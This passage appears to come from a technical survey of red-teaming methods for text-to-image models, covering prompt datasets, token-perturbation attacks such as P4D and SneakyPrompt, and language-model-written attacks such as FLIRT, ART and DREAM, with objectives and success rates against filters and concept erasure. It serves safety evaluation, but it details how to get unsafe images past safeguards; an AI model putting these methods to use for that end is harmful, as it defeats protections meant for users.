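| Seed2Harvest, with both | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% | 535 |

*From Seed to Harvest* describes the success rates of the expanded and original sets as comparable, but the expanded set had a lower success rate on two of the three classifiers. A drop is not surprising, because the researchers scored images that participants had picked out as harmful for the human prompts, but whatever the models generated for the new ones. A set with a lower success rate can still be more useful if it reveals more kinds of failure.

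The main evidence that the expanded set covers more is its place names. They rose from 58 to 535, and their Shannon entropy, which increases when names are more numerous and more evenly used, went from 5.28 to 7.48. However, the expanded set is almost 28 times as large as the original, and more prompts will usually mention more places. One of the seven strategies also tells the language models to change the location. If a prompt produces an insulting picture of people in one country, trying it with fifty others can show whether the model has the same problem elsewhere, but the fifty prompts are still variations on one idea.

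The expanded set also may not test the four harms equally well, even though its starting prompts were balanced across the four categories. The Stable Diffusion filter recognises only sexual concepts, yet it flagged 40.7% of the images from the bias category, slightly more than the 39.6% from the sexual category. Either the filter was often wrong or many of the bias prompts led to sexual images. Either way, these results don't measure how many stereotypes the prompts revealed.

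The method is also limited by the competition it draws on. The researchers warn that if the original prompts lack variety, the expanded set may repeat their biases, and that language models trained mostly on English may write stereotyped prompts about places poorly covered in their training data. Because all seven strategies came from the participants, Seed2Harvest is better suited to finding variations on known failures than to finding new kinds of failure.

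### Prompts collected from the web

Researchers can collect text that people have already written instead of asking them to write difficult prompts. The best-known such dataset is Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), which the paper "Safe Latent Diffusion" introduced in 2023. It has 4,703 prompts from Lexica, a searchable gallery of AI-generated images and their prompts. The prompts came from searches for terms related to seven subjects: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity.

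Real users wrote the prompts in I2P to get pictures they wanted, so the prompts resemble everyday use more closely than the output of many automated attacks. But the search terms used to collect them determined which subjects appear, and none of the seven categories covers deceptive pictures of real people or stereotypes as such. Lexica's contributors were also early enthusiasts of Stable Diffusion, and they didn't have to get their prompts past the layered safeguards of a modern commercial service.

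*Unsafe Diffusion*, a 2023 paper, instead derived its categories from generated images. According to Quaye and colleagues, its researchers chose prompts that were likely to produce unsafe images from Lexica and from 4chan, an online message board known for offensive content. They grouped the resulting images into 16 clusters and looked for common themes. The resulting categories of harm were sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content, plus a miscellaneous group.

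This approach can reveal categories that the researchers did not expect, but it will miss subjects that users of the two sites don't write about, and 4chan users are hardly representative of people who use image generators. *Unsafe Diffusion* and I2P both include prompts from Lexica, so if a safeguard does well on both, the second result adds less evidence than it would if the prompts came from unrelated sources.

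### How public datasets age

Once a dataset is public, developers can train a model on its prompts or adjust a filter until it blocks them. At the extreme, a provider could put all 4,703 I2P prompts on a blocklist and score perfectly on the dataset, but a user who changed one word in a prompt would still get the same picture. Training usually has broader effects than a blocklist, but in a fine-tuning experiment by Li and colleagues, resistance to prompts from one attack method often did not extend to prompts from another.

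A safeguard can therefore score well on a standard dataset and still have serious weaknesses. *SteerDiff* (2024) presents a safeguard for open models that achieved the best results of its time on I2P. Automated attacks aimed at nudity still succeeded against it 25.4% of the time, though this was a lower rate than for any competing safeguard the paper tested.

The failure rate on a dataset can also drop when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a prompt gives an unsafe image one time in twelve. A competitor who sees 12 images has about a 65% chance of getting at least one unsafe image and can then submit the prompt. Someone who later tests the same model with one image per prompt will see a failure only about 8% of the time. Collections like Adversarial Nibbler contain the prompts that happened to work, so a lower failure rate in a later test could reflect luck in the original selection as well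 as better safeguards.

As models improve, a fixed set of prompts produces fewer unsafe pictures for developers to study. When OpenAI ran its 3,112 prompts on the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which tries to turn a harmful request into a safe one, the first run produced so few unsafe pictures that the company had to repeat the prompts to collect enough for its analysis. In 6,944 attempts, the model produced 464 pictures that broke the rules, or 6.7%, compared with 22% in the standard mode. But the filters caught only 87.5% of these, compared with 96.1% in the standard mode. As a result, about 0.8% of attempts got past both the model and the filters in thinking mode, almost the same as the 0.9% in standard mode. The remaining unsafe pictures were apparently harder for the filters to recognise, which a test of the image model alone would not have shown.

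Changing the test can affect the result as much as changing the model. In April 2026, 0.9% of OpenAI's adversarial prompts got an unsafe image past the safeguards of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in its standard mode. When OpenAI used the same product as the baseline for Images 2.5 in September, the figure was 1.64%. The company does not explain the difference, which could come from new prompts, stricter judging or changes to the safeguards. The newer model's score of 1.09% looks better than the September baseline but worse than the April figure.

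Prompts stay useful for longer if they are kept secret, because nobody outside can train models against them. But outsiders then cannot check how varied the prompts are or run them on another company's system. Adversarial Nibbler published its dataset but advises against using it as the only safety test or to rank models, because providers can change the systems behind their public interfaces without notice. It recommends continually adding new prompts and combining them with requests from real users. Seed2Harvest released its code and the human prompts but withheld the 27,650 new ones, because someone could use them to produce harmful images in bulk.

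## How do text-perturbation attacks alter a prompt, and how far can they reach?

Seed2Harvest has language models write variations on human prompts, then tests them all in one batch. A text-perturbation attack also begins with an existing prompt, but it scores each change and uses the score to choose the next one. It keeps replacing or adding tokens until the safeguards fail or it runs out of attempts.

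### The shared loop

Most automated methods repeat the same few steps, as Li and colleagues point out:

1. Take a starting prompt, often an open request that the target system refuses or turns into a harmless picture.
2. Change one or more tokens.
3. Score the new prompt by how close it comes to producing the forbidden picture.
4. Use the score to choose the next change, and repeat until the score reaches a threshold or the budget runs out.

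The program then stores its last attempt and moves on to another starting prompt.

Suppose a provider has erased balloons from its model, and a tester starts with "a red balloon above a fairground". The model draws the fairground under an empty sky. The tester scores each picture from 0 to 1 with a balloon detector and accepts anything above 0.8. In this invented run, capital letters stand for the tokens that the program tries:

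| Round | Prompt | Picture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a red balloon above a fairground | Empty sky | 0.05 |
| 1 | a red A above a fairground | A red kite | 0.20 |
| 1 | a red B above a fairground | A red lamp | 0.15 |
| 2 | a red A C above a fairground | A round red kite | 0.45 |
| 3 | a red A C D a fairground | A red balloon | 0.85 |

After round 1, the program keeps A because it scored better than B. B might have produced a balloon in combination with another token, but the program has dropped B and won't test those combinations. This is called a greedy search because it takes the best single step available each time. It can therefore miss a combination whose parts are useless alone.

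The program is also unlikely to reach "children at a fair with strings tied to their wrists", a plain English prompt that might well produce balloons. It would have to change nearly every word, and the half-changed sentences along the way would probably score badly.

Real attacks differ in where they put the new tokens. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) lists replacing words, adding words before or after the prompt, and rewriting the whole prompt without requiring the result to read as language. What an attack measures to score prompts matters more, because it determines how much access the tester needs.

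### Attacks through the text encoder

The text embedding guides the image model, so an attack can target the text encoder alone without running the slower image model. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) does this with QF-Attack, which adds five characters to the end of a prompt. It searches for the five that most reduce the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the original. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

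The test used 20 simple, harmless prompts, with ten images for each. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 0.277 to 0.203 when a genetic algorithm chose the characters. This kind of algorithm keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by altering the best. Random characters lowered the score only to 0.271, so most of the drop came from the search.

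A second version of QF-Attack removes a chosen subject from a picture. For a prompt about a snake and a young man, the researchers compared ten pairs of sentences, one with the young man and one without, to find which numbers in the embedding shifted consistently. The attack then changed only those numbers, which removed the man from the picture but kept the snake.

QF-Attack was therefore a tool for spoiling or erasing content, and it makes a poor test for unsafe output. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to test for unsafe output, and 51.6% of 95 sexual prompts produced nudity on plain Stable Diffusion, compared with 52.6% without any attack. Researchers still study the underlying weakness. *CAHS-Attack* (2025) pursues the same objective with a newer search method, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025)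 trains CLIP's text encoder to withstand small changes such as a single altered character.

Ring-A-Bell, the attack that Hsu and colleagues built, gives the embedding somewhere to go. The tester first writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the forbidden concept, such as "a child holding a balloon" and "a child holding a flag". Subtracting one embedding from the other and averaging over $N$ pairs gives a direction that represents the concept:

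$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{\text{with}}) - f(P_i^{\text{without}})\right].$$

Here $f$ is the text encoder. The program adds this direction to the embedding of the starting prompt $P$, with a strength $\eta$, and searches for real tokens whose embedding comes closest to the sum:

$$\min_{\hat{P}\,\in\,S^K}\;\left\|f(\hat{P}) - \left(f(P) + \eta\,\hat{c}\right)\right\|^2.$$

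$S$ is the vocabulary and $K$ is the length of the new prompt. The starting prompt doesn't have to mention balloons, because the added direction supplies them, so it could be "A fairground at dusk".

A model treated with ESD produced nudity for 12.6% of the 95 sexual prompts as originally written, and for 35.8% after Ring-A-Bell altered them. The rate rose to 55.8% when Hsu and colleagues ran the attack with three different settings and counted a prompt as a success if any of them produced nudity.

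The direction captures only what the tester's examples contain. For violence, attacks built from 20 pairs about blood succeeded against ESD 66% of the time. With 30 pairs, which also covered firearms and robbery, the rate fell to 54%. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the classifier they used to measure success detects blood more readily than other violence, which would explain why the narrower set scored higher.

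MMA-Diffusion skips the concept direction and aims straight at the embedding of an openly forbidden request. As Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *MMA-Diffusion*, describe it, the program begins with random tokens. At each position, gradients estimate how much every token in the vocabulary would improve the match. The program tests a sample of prompts made with the top-ranked tokens, keeps the best one and starts the next round from there. It never picks a word from a list of sensitive words, because the researchers assumed that a prompt filter works from such a list. (MMA-Diffusion also has a separate component that alters pictures users upload for editing, which is outside the prompt space.)

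### Attacks through the image model

Concept erasure usually changes the denoising network and leaves the text encoder as it was. If a model had been changed this way to erase red balloons, an attack that exactly reproduced the embedding of "a red balloon" would gain nothing, because the model would respond as if the tester had typed those words. Inexact matches can still produce the erased concept, but a tester who has the weights can attack the changed network directly.

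Prompting4Debugging, or P4D, does this by comparing two models. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, first give the open request $P$ to an unrestricted model, which draws the forbidden picture. They add noise to that picture's latent to get $z_t$, then have both models estimate the noise. The unrestricted model, with weights $\theta$, works from the open request, and the protected model, with weights $\theta'$, works from the attack's own tokens $P^*$. The program adjusts those tokens to make the two estimates agree:

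$$\mathcal{L} = \left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, W(P), t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, P^*, t)\right\|^2.$$

$W$ is the text encoder, and $P^*$ enters the network as an embedding. If the two networks remove the same noise at every step, they should produce nearly the same picture.

Gradient-based optimization makes small adjustments, but tokens are discrete. P4D therefore keeps a continuous version of the prompt, rounds each part of it to the nearest real token, computes the gradient there and applies the correction to the continuous version. The rounding ensures that a person could type the resulting prompt, which isn't possible with attacks that feed the network embeddings no text produces.

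UnlearnDiffAtk doesn't need the unrestricted model. As a side effect of training, a diffusion model predicts the noise in a picture more accurately when the text describes the picture well. In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) use this by adding noise to a picture of the forbidden thing, which can come from the web, and searching for text that makes the protected model predict that noise as accurately as possible. If the picture shows a balloon, the model treats text that helps it remove the noise as a description of a balloon.

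Some of the tests used harmless objects. After ESD had erased parachutes from a model, it still generated one for 4% of 50 prompts that asked for it. The share rose to 48% with P4D and to 54% with UnlearnDiffAtk, which added only three tokens to each prompt. Rubbish trucks were harder to recover, with shares of 2% before any attack, 20% with P4D and 24% with UnlearnDiffAtk. When Forget-Me-Not was used to erase parachutes instead, the model generated them for 46% of the prompts before any attack and 100% afterwards.

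### An attack on the filter

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) is a black-box attack designed for commercial services whose weights are secret. It leaves most of the prompt alone and replaces only the words that trigger the filter. A small neural network builds a made-up replacement word from pieces in CLIP's vocabulary, and the attack sends the altered prompt to the service.

The network learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. If a prompt produces a picture, the network's reward is the picture's similarity to the original request, measured by a local copy of CLIP. If the filter blocks the prompt, the network receives a penalty that grows with the number of attempts. After five blocked attempts in a row, the program marks one more word of the prompt for replacement and starts again.

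To demonstrate SneakyPrompt harmlessly, Yang, Hui and colleagues put a filter for cats and dogs on DALL·E 2, and the attack still got pictures of both. In their geometric explanation, prompts that mean nearly the same thing form a small ball in the embedding space, and the filter's boundary cuts through the ball. SneakyPrompt searches for a point in the ball on the permitted side of the boundary, so it fails if the filter covers the whole ball. Filters have moved closer to full coverage. According to *Multimodal Prompt Decoupling Attack on the Safety Filters in Text-to-Image Models* (2025), the stronger filters on current models resist most of the earlier attacks.

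| Attack | Change to the text | What the tester needs | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| QF-Attack | Five characters at the end | Text encoder | Genetic algorithm, about 1,000 candidates |
| Ring-A-Bell | A new prompt of 16 to 77 tokens | Text encoder | Genetic algorithm, 3,000 generations |
| MMA-Diffusion | A new prompt, grown from random tokens | Text encoder and its gradients | Greedy swaps, ranked by gradient |
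| P4D | 16 new tokens, or one inserted after every three | Weights of the protected model and an unrestricted one | 3,000 gradient steps |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Three to five tokens in front | Weights of the protected model and a target picture | Gradient steps |
| SneakyPrompt | Made-up words in place of filtered ones | The service's replies and a local text encoder | Reinforcement learning, at most 60 rounds |

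### Prompts that had looked safe

P4D became well known for a result from 2023. Chin and colleagues reported that about half of the prompts that existing safety tests had classed as safe could be turned into unsafe ones. They took prompts from I2P and kept those that gave an inappropriate picture on plain Stable Diffusion but only safe pictures, out of three, on a protected model. They then ran both versions of P4D on the prompts that were left. For nudity, these percentages of prompts became unsafe:

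| Safeguard | Random tokens inserted | P4D, 16 new tokens | P4D, inserted tokens | Either version of P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 66.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum setting | 22.9% | 25.7% | 38.7% | 52.7% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong setting | 23.1% | 34.0% | 37.8% | 55.3% |
| Negative prompts | 18.2% | 25.4% | 20.4% | 41.0% |

Negative prompts steer the model away from a list of words as it generates an image. The figure of "about half" matches the last column, where each starting prompt had two chances to fail. A single version of P4D usually succeeded on a fifth to two fifths of the prompts, and did better only against ESD.

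The column for random tokens shows that inserting them, without any search, made 14% to 23% of the "safe" prompts unsafe. Against negative prompts, P4D's inserted tokens did hardly better than random ones. Some of these prompts may have seemed safe only because of the random seeds used for their first three pictures. Against ESD, however, the search made a large difference. Sixteen tokens chosen by P4D succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 1% for sixteen random tokens.

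The result applies to safeguards from 2022 and 2023 on early versions of Stable Diffusion. More generally, a safe picture in response to a benchmark prompt is weak evidence that prompts differing by a few tokens will also produce safe pictures.

### Altered text is easy to filter

Li and colleagues later tested prompts from five of these attacks against a common set of safeguards, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. For sexual content, with three images per prompt, the success rates were:

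| Prompts | No safeguard | UCE (concept erasure) | Safety Checker | Text classifier | Keyword-and-gibberish filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, written by people | 51.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 37.5% | 26.5% |
| QF-Attack | 23.8% | 1.3% | 11.9% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| SneakyPrompt | 61.7% | 16.5% | 30.5% | 12.5% | 51.8% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 91.0% | 59.9% | 40.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| P4D | 78.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
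| UnlearnDiffAtk | 83.0% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 48.3% | 7.6% |

MMA-Diffusion has the highest score on the plain model and on UCE, but almost none of its prompts get past the two text filters. Unaltered human prompts succeed far more often against those filters. The gibberish check seems to stop MMA-Diffusion, rather than the keyword list, which the attack is designed to avoid. When Li and colleagues combined a keyword filter with ESD and the Safety Checker, 14.4% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts still succeeded. None got past a perplexity filter, which rejects improbable text without using a word list.

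Attacks that keep more of the original sentence succeed more often behind filters. SneakyPrompt changes only a few words, and 51.8% of its prompts succeeded behind the keyword-and-gibberish filter. UnlearnDiffAtk adds a few tokens before an otherwise intact prompt and scored 48.3% behind the text classifier. Its starting prompts for unsafe content came from I2P, and I2P prompts scored 37.5% behind the same classifier with no attack, so the added tokens probably account for only part of its success.

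These figures show that the existing prompts fail, but they don't rule out the method. MMA-Diffusion's prompts have the same average similarity to one another, 0.63, in every test on sexual content, which suggests that Li and colleagues ran one fixed set of prompts against all the safeguards without adapting the attack. An attacker who knew about the perplexity filter could penalise improbable text during the search. Fewer prompts would then meet both this constraint and the attack's original goal, but the table doesn't show how many. With an open model, the attacker can also delete the filter, in which case the score on the bare model is the relevant one.

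### Why the search stays close to home

Even a few tokens allow an enormous number of changes. *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack* (2024), a later attack of the same kind, chooses from every token in CLIP's vocabulary at each position it alters. There are about $10^{14}$ ways to put three tokens in front of a prompt, and about $3 \times 10^{23}$ ways to put five. No search tries more than a tiny fraction of these. QF-Attack's genetic algorithm tests about a thousand candidates, and Ring-A-Bell's, with a population of 200, tests at most about 600,000.

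Gradients help a program choose which candidates to try, but they are unreliable because a gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, and swapping one token for another is a large one. Li and colleagues argue that attacks therefore improve only one token at a time, which keeps them close to their starting text and makes the result depend heavily on it.

Chin and colleagues' experiments with prompt length support the point that an attack's results depend on its starting conditions. They ran P4D against ESD with 8, 16 and 32 tokens, and it turned 54.9%, 50.7% and 59.0% of the prompts, respectively. Together the three runs turned 77.9%, so almost a fifth of all the prompts were missed at 32 tokens but turned at a shorter length.

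MMA-Diffusion and the 16-token version of P4D begin with random tokens, so the prompts they produce can look nothing like the original, but their objectives keep those prompts close to it in meaning. P4D's loss is lowest when the protected model behaves exactly as the unrestricted one did with the original prompt. MMA-Diffusion scores highest when its text has the same embedding as the original. A perfect run of either produces the picture the tester originally asked for.

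This limits coverage in a way that a better search would not fix. A thousand runs from prompts about balloons over fairgrounds would produce a thousand strange wordings of the same request, and no meaning that was absent from the starting prompts. Ring-A-Bell can reach slightly further because it can add a concept to a scene that lacked it, but the tester still has to supply both the concept and the scene.

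Each run also starts from scratch. Li and colleagues note that the loop discards everything except the final prompt before it begins again. A run may therefore spend an hour on a token that an earlier run took an hour to rule out. Similar starting prompts tend to lead to similar results, so later runs add less and less. SneakyPrompt trains a network as it searches, but only for one starting prompt at a time.

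UnlearnDiffAtk is faster than P4D, but it is still slow because each step involves the image model. Zhang and colleagues needed an average of 26.3 minutes per prompt on one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics processor, compared with 34.7 minutes for P4D. At that rate, a thousand starting prompts would take about 18 days, and not every run would succeed. Attacks that use only the text encoder avoid this delay, but they run without any information about how the protected image model will respond.

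Developers also have trouble learning from the output, because a row of word fragments doesn't show which association the safeguard missed. With a readable prompt, such as "children at a fair with strings tied to their wrists", they can see the association and think of others like it. P4D's inserted-token version partly solves this, because the original prompt remains visible between the added tokens.

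### What a narrow search can prove

A robustness claim covers every prompt in some set, so one counterexample refutes it. Zhang and colleagues take this approach from research on image classifiers, where testers look for the worst case near a given input rather than estimate how often failures occur. If a developer says a model can no longer draw parachutes, and three extra tokens make it draw one, the claim is false, however little of the prompt space the attack searched.

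Such a counterexample also implies that the network's weights still contain the knowledge needed to draw a parachute, either as a whole or as parts the model can assemble. Three tokens from CLIP's vocabulary carry less than 47 bits of information, far too little to specify what a parachute looks like. ESD had made the knowledge in the weights harder to reach with ordinary words.

Chin and colleagues answer the objection that nobody types gibberish by arguing that a model shouldn't produce prohibited pictures however unlikely the prompt. Their argument is convincing for deliberate misuse, because one person can find a working string and thousands can copy it. It is much less convincing for people who come across an unsafe picture by accident, because one failure on an ordinary sentence, such as one about a fair, matters more to them than a hundred failures on word fragments.

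A failed attack proves far less than a successful one, because the search may have missed prompts that work. Chin and colleagues showed this by switching off part of Safe Latent Diffusion while P4D searched for prompts, then switching it back on to test them. The ordinary procedure also tests prompts with the safeguard fully active, but switching part of it off during the search raised the success rate of P4D's 16-token version from 25.7% to 41.0% at the safeguard's maximum setting, and from 34.0% to 50.3% at its strong setting. The safeguard had made working prompts harder to find without stopping them from working, so a developer who relied on the ordinary search would have underestimated how many starting prompts an attacker could turn into working ones.

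## Do attacks written by language models search more widely?

A language model can rewrite "a red balloon above a fairground" as "children at a fair with strings tied to their wrists" in one step, which text-perturbation attacks are unlikely to do. It can also use idioms, stories and cultural references that a token-swapping search would find only by chance. Since 2023, researchers have therefore used language models to write test prompts, and a classifier or a second model to identify which ones worked.

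Readable prompts have an advantage against filters. The perplexity filter that stopped every MMA-Diffusion prompt made little difference to two of the newer methods. With the filter in place, Li and colleagues measured success rates of 91.9% for FLIRT and 90.4% for their own method, DREAM. But a thousand fluent prompts can all describe the same scene. How widely a method searches depends largely on what it carries over from one attempt to the next, and on whether it adjusts single prompts, a distribution of prompts or a general strategy for writing them.

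### Improving one prompt at a time

One simple approach is to give a language model a few example attacks and update them as it writes new ones. In *FLIRT*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave a small language model an instruction and four example prompts that people had written to provoke unsafe images. The model wrote a similar prompt, Stable Diffusion generated an image from it, and two classifiers checked the image. If either flagged it as unsafe, the new prompt could replace one of the examples. This loop ran 1,000 times. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so it learned only through changes to the examples.

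The results depended heavily on the rule for replacing examples:

| Rule | Plain Stable Diffusion: unsafe images | Plain Stable Diffusion: different prompts | Safe Latent Diffusion, medium: unsafe images | Safe Latent Diffusion, medium: different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the oldest example | 54.2% | 40.3% | 54.7% | 66.8% |
| Replace only the most recent example | 63.1% | 94.2% | 49.8% | 96.8% |
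| Keep the highest-scoring examples | 85.2% | 57.1% | 90.8% | 30.8% |

Keeping the highest-scoring prompts gave the most unsafe images, but once the language model had an effective prompt, it tended to repeat it. The second rule avoids this by leaving most of the human examples in place, which also keeps the new prompts close to those examples. When Mehrabi and colleagues added a score for variety to the third rule, the share of different prompts rose and the share of unsafe images fell.

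How much the search narrows also depends on which language model writes the prompts. With BLOOM, the highest-scorer rule produced unsafe images 86.6% of the time against the weakest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, but only 3.9% of the prompts were distinct, or about 39 in 1,000 attempts. With Falcon, the same rule and target gave 95.4% unsafe images and 90.5% distinct prompts. These figures overstate variety because only exact repeats are removed, so near-identical prompts still count as distinct.

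FLIRT often produces prompts that openly describe something harmful. *ART* (2024) left FLIRT out of its comparisons for that reason and looked for implicitly adversarial prompts, which read as harmless but lead to harmful pictures. ART uses a writer, a guide and a group of judges. Each run begins with the prompt "a pic of a cat", a category of harm and some related keywords. The writer rewrites the prompt, and the target system generates a picture from it. The guide, a model that can interpret images, compares the picture with the category and suggests a change. For example, if balloons were forbidden and the picture showed an empty fairground, the guide might suggest adding families and stalls. After 50 rounds, the judges discard prompts that read as harmful and check the pictures from the rest.

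Ordinary language models were poor at writing harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures, so the researchers trained ART's writer and guide models to do it. They searched Lexica, the gallery behind the I2P dataset, for 81 keywords and kept 15,607 prompts that text classifiers labeled safe but whose pictures image classifiers flagged. They then trained the models to turn one such prompt into another from a different category. ART therefore needs no harmful starting prompt, but the harmless-looking prompts it learned from were ones that Lexica's users had written and the keywords had retrieved.

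On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 56.25% of ART's prompts passed the text judges and produced at least one flagged picture out of five. Ordinary photo captions did so 6.27% of the time, which suggests the judges flag pictures rather readily. In tests by Li and colleagues, only 14.9% of ART's prompts for sexual content succeeded on the same model, compared with 48.6% for that category in *ART*. The two papers used different judges and numbers of images, so the figures don't measure quite the same thing.

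To save memory, ART's models receive only the latest prompt, so the language model that writes the prompts can return in round 40 to an idea that failed in round 5. ICER, a 2024 method, stores successful prompts and gives them to its language model as examples. AdvPIE (Ma et al., 2026) records its most successful prompts, as well as individual tokens.

AdvPIE's judge gives the picture and the prompt separate harmfulness scores between −1 and 1. The program combines them as

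$$s = 0.8\,s^{\text{img}} - 0.2\,s^{\text{txt}}.$$

Suppose the prompt about strings tied to wrists gives a balloon. With a picture score of 0.9 and a prompt score of −0.8, $s$ is 0.88. A prompt that openly asks for a balloon and gets one might score 0.9 on both, and $s$ would be only 0.54. The program assigns $s$ to every token in the prompt and averages each token's scores over the run. When the writer chooses its next token, the program adjusts the score $\ell$ that the language model gives each candidate. For a token with a positive average $\bar{s}$, the new score is

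$$\ell' = \ell + \frac{\alpha\,\bar{s}\,\sigma}{1 + \beta n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the model's scores at that point, $n$ counts the token's past appearances, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5. If "strings" kept its average of 0.88, its boost would be about $0.29\sigma$ after one appearance and $0.07\sigma$ after ten. The shrinking boost discourages the writer from repeating itself. Tokens with negative averages receive a penalty that doesn't shrink.

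Both kinds of memory help AdvPIE. On a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with safety guidance, its success rate for sexual content was 36.7% according to one judge. Removing the token adjustment lowered the rate to 25.2%, and removing the guidance based on earlier scores lowered it to 21.3%. A token's average score is a crude summary, though, because unsafe meanings often come from combinations of tokens. For example, AdvPIE gives "strings" the same score whether it appears with balloons at a fair or a violin in a concert hall.

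Each run of AdvPIE also needs a starting prompt. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 harmless ones for each of 11 categories of harm, so no run started from a subject outside those categories. Success rose with the number of rounds until about round 250 and then levelled off. This could equally mean that the target system has few weaknesses left or that this writer and judge can't find the rest.

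JailFuzzer, another prompt-by-prompt method, uses several language and vision-language agents to mutate prompts. Li and colleagues found that it was the most effective earlier method against filters, where 42.0% to 59.1% of its prompts for sexual content succeeded. It did worse on most models with concept erasure. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because JailFuzzer relies on feedback about whether a filter blocked the last attempt, and an erased model gives no such feedback because it returns a harmless picture instead of a refusal.

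GenBreak (CVPR 2026) fine-tunes the language model that writes its attack prompts on a curated set of prompts, then trains it by reinforcement learning against a stand-in image model. The rewards favour harmful images, prompts that get past filters, and variety. This makes the search less dependent on any one starting prompt, but the curated set still determines where training begins, and the stand-in model affects which prompts earn a reward.

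### Rewarding novelty

Reinforcement learning has its own tendency to collapse. It makes rewarded prompts more likely, so the first few that work soon crowd out the rest. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, try to prevent this by also rewarding the writer for prompts unlike its earlier ones. They train the writer $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big].$$

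Here $R(y)$ is the harmfulness of the target's output $y$. The second term keeps the writer close to an ordinary language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that it doesn't produce gibberish. The third favours less predictable prompts $x$. The terms $B_i$ are the novelty rewards, one based on shared sequences of words and the other on similarity of meaning. Both compare a prompt with every prompt the writer has produced during training, so a tenth prompt about balloons at a fair gets a smaller novelty reward than the first.

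Randomness alone would not have the same effect. A language model that chooses evenly among five very different prompts is varied and unpredictable, but this does not lead it to search for a sixth. Hong and colleagues found that rewarding unpredictability by itself added little variety, while rewarding novelty added much more.

On image models, the method has had mixed results. In *ART*'s tests on plain Stable Diffusion 1.5, 44.31% of the method's prompts both read as harmless and produced a flagged image. Li and colleagues tried it on CA, a version of the model that treats the unwanted concept as a safe, related one. Its success rate averaged 47% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, and some attempts stayed below 5%. Their explanation is that when nearly every prompt fails, the few lucky successes earn such large rewards that the language model keeps repeating them despite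 the novelty terms.

Kharlapenko and colleagues found a sharper limit when they attacked FLUX.2, a recent open image model, behind OpenAI's moderation filter. With the filter on a lenient setting, 13.0% of the attack's images were unsafe. When they used the trained language model against a strict setting, none were. Training it on the strict setting from the start also failed, because there were almost no successes to learn from. A novelty reward can push the language model towards new prompts, but it doesn't show which of them are closer to producing an unsafe image.

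### Learning a whole distribution

DREAM treats unsafe prompts as a probability distribution and trains a language model to imitate it, whereas the methods discussed so far reward or revise individual prompts. Each training update changes the probability of every prompt the model could write, so what the model learns from one part of the prompt space can carry over to another. After training, it can generate as many prompts as the tester wants without further searching.

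Let $q^*(x)$ be the distribution the tester would like to sample from, and $p_\theta(x)$ the chance that the language model, with weights $\theta$, writes prompt $x$. Li and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,q^*) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x) - \log q^*(x)\big].$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The difficulty is that nobody knows $q^*$ or has a representative sample from it. Li and colleagues therefore define it indirectly, through an energy $E(x)$ that is low for the prompts they want:

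$$q^*(x) = \frac{e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z}.$$

The number $\beta$ controls how strongly $q^*$ favours low energy, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\log q^*(x) = -\beta E(x) - \log Z$, and substituting this into the divergence gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,q^*) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x) + \beta E(x)\big] + \log Z.$$

Calculating $Z$ would mean running every possible prompt, but it doesn't depend on $\theta$, so training can ignore it. Dividing the rest by $\beta$ leaves the objective

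$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\Big[E(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log p_\theta(x)\Big].$$

The first part rewards the model for writing low-energy prompts. The average of $\log p_\theta(x)$ is the negative of the distribution's entropy, so the second part rewards the model for spreading its probability over many prompts. Without the second part, the best solution would be to write the lowest-energy prompt every time.

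BLIP-2, a vision-language model, is used to calculate the energy by comparing the target's picture with a written description, such as "an image containing a balloon". A closer match gives a lower energy. A picture of a round red kite would have a lower energy than one of an empty sky, so the writer can make progress before the target produces a picture of a balloon.

#### The added diversity term

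In practice, the entropy term did not produce enough variety. Entropy increases with the number of different strings, even if they all mean much the same. A writer that chose evenly among the 160,000 versions of "a cat on a sofa" would have high entropy, but all its prompts would describe the same scene. Li and colleagues also suspect that $q^*$ itself puts most of its probability on a few explicit words and closely related ones.

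They therefore add a penalty for similar meanings. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of a prompt, the penalty is the average cosine similarity between pairs of prompts that the model writes:

$$E_{\text{div}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim p_\theta}\big[\cos(e(x), e(x'))\big].$$

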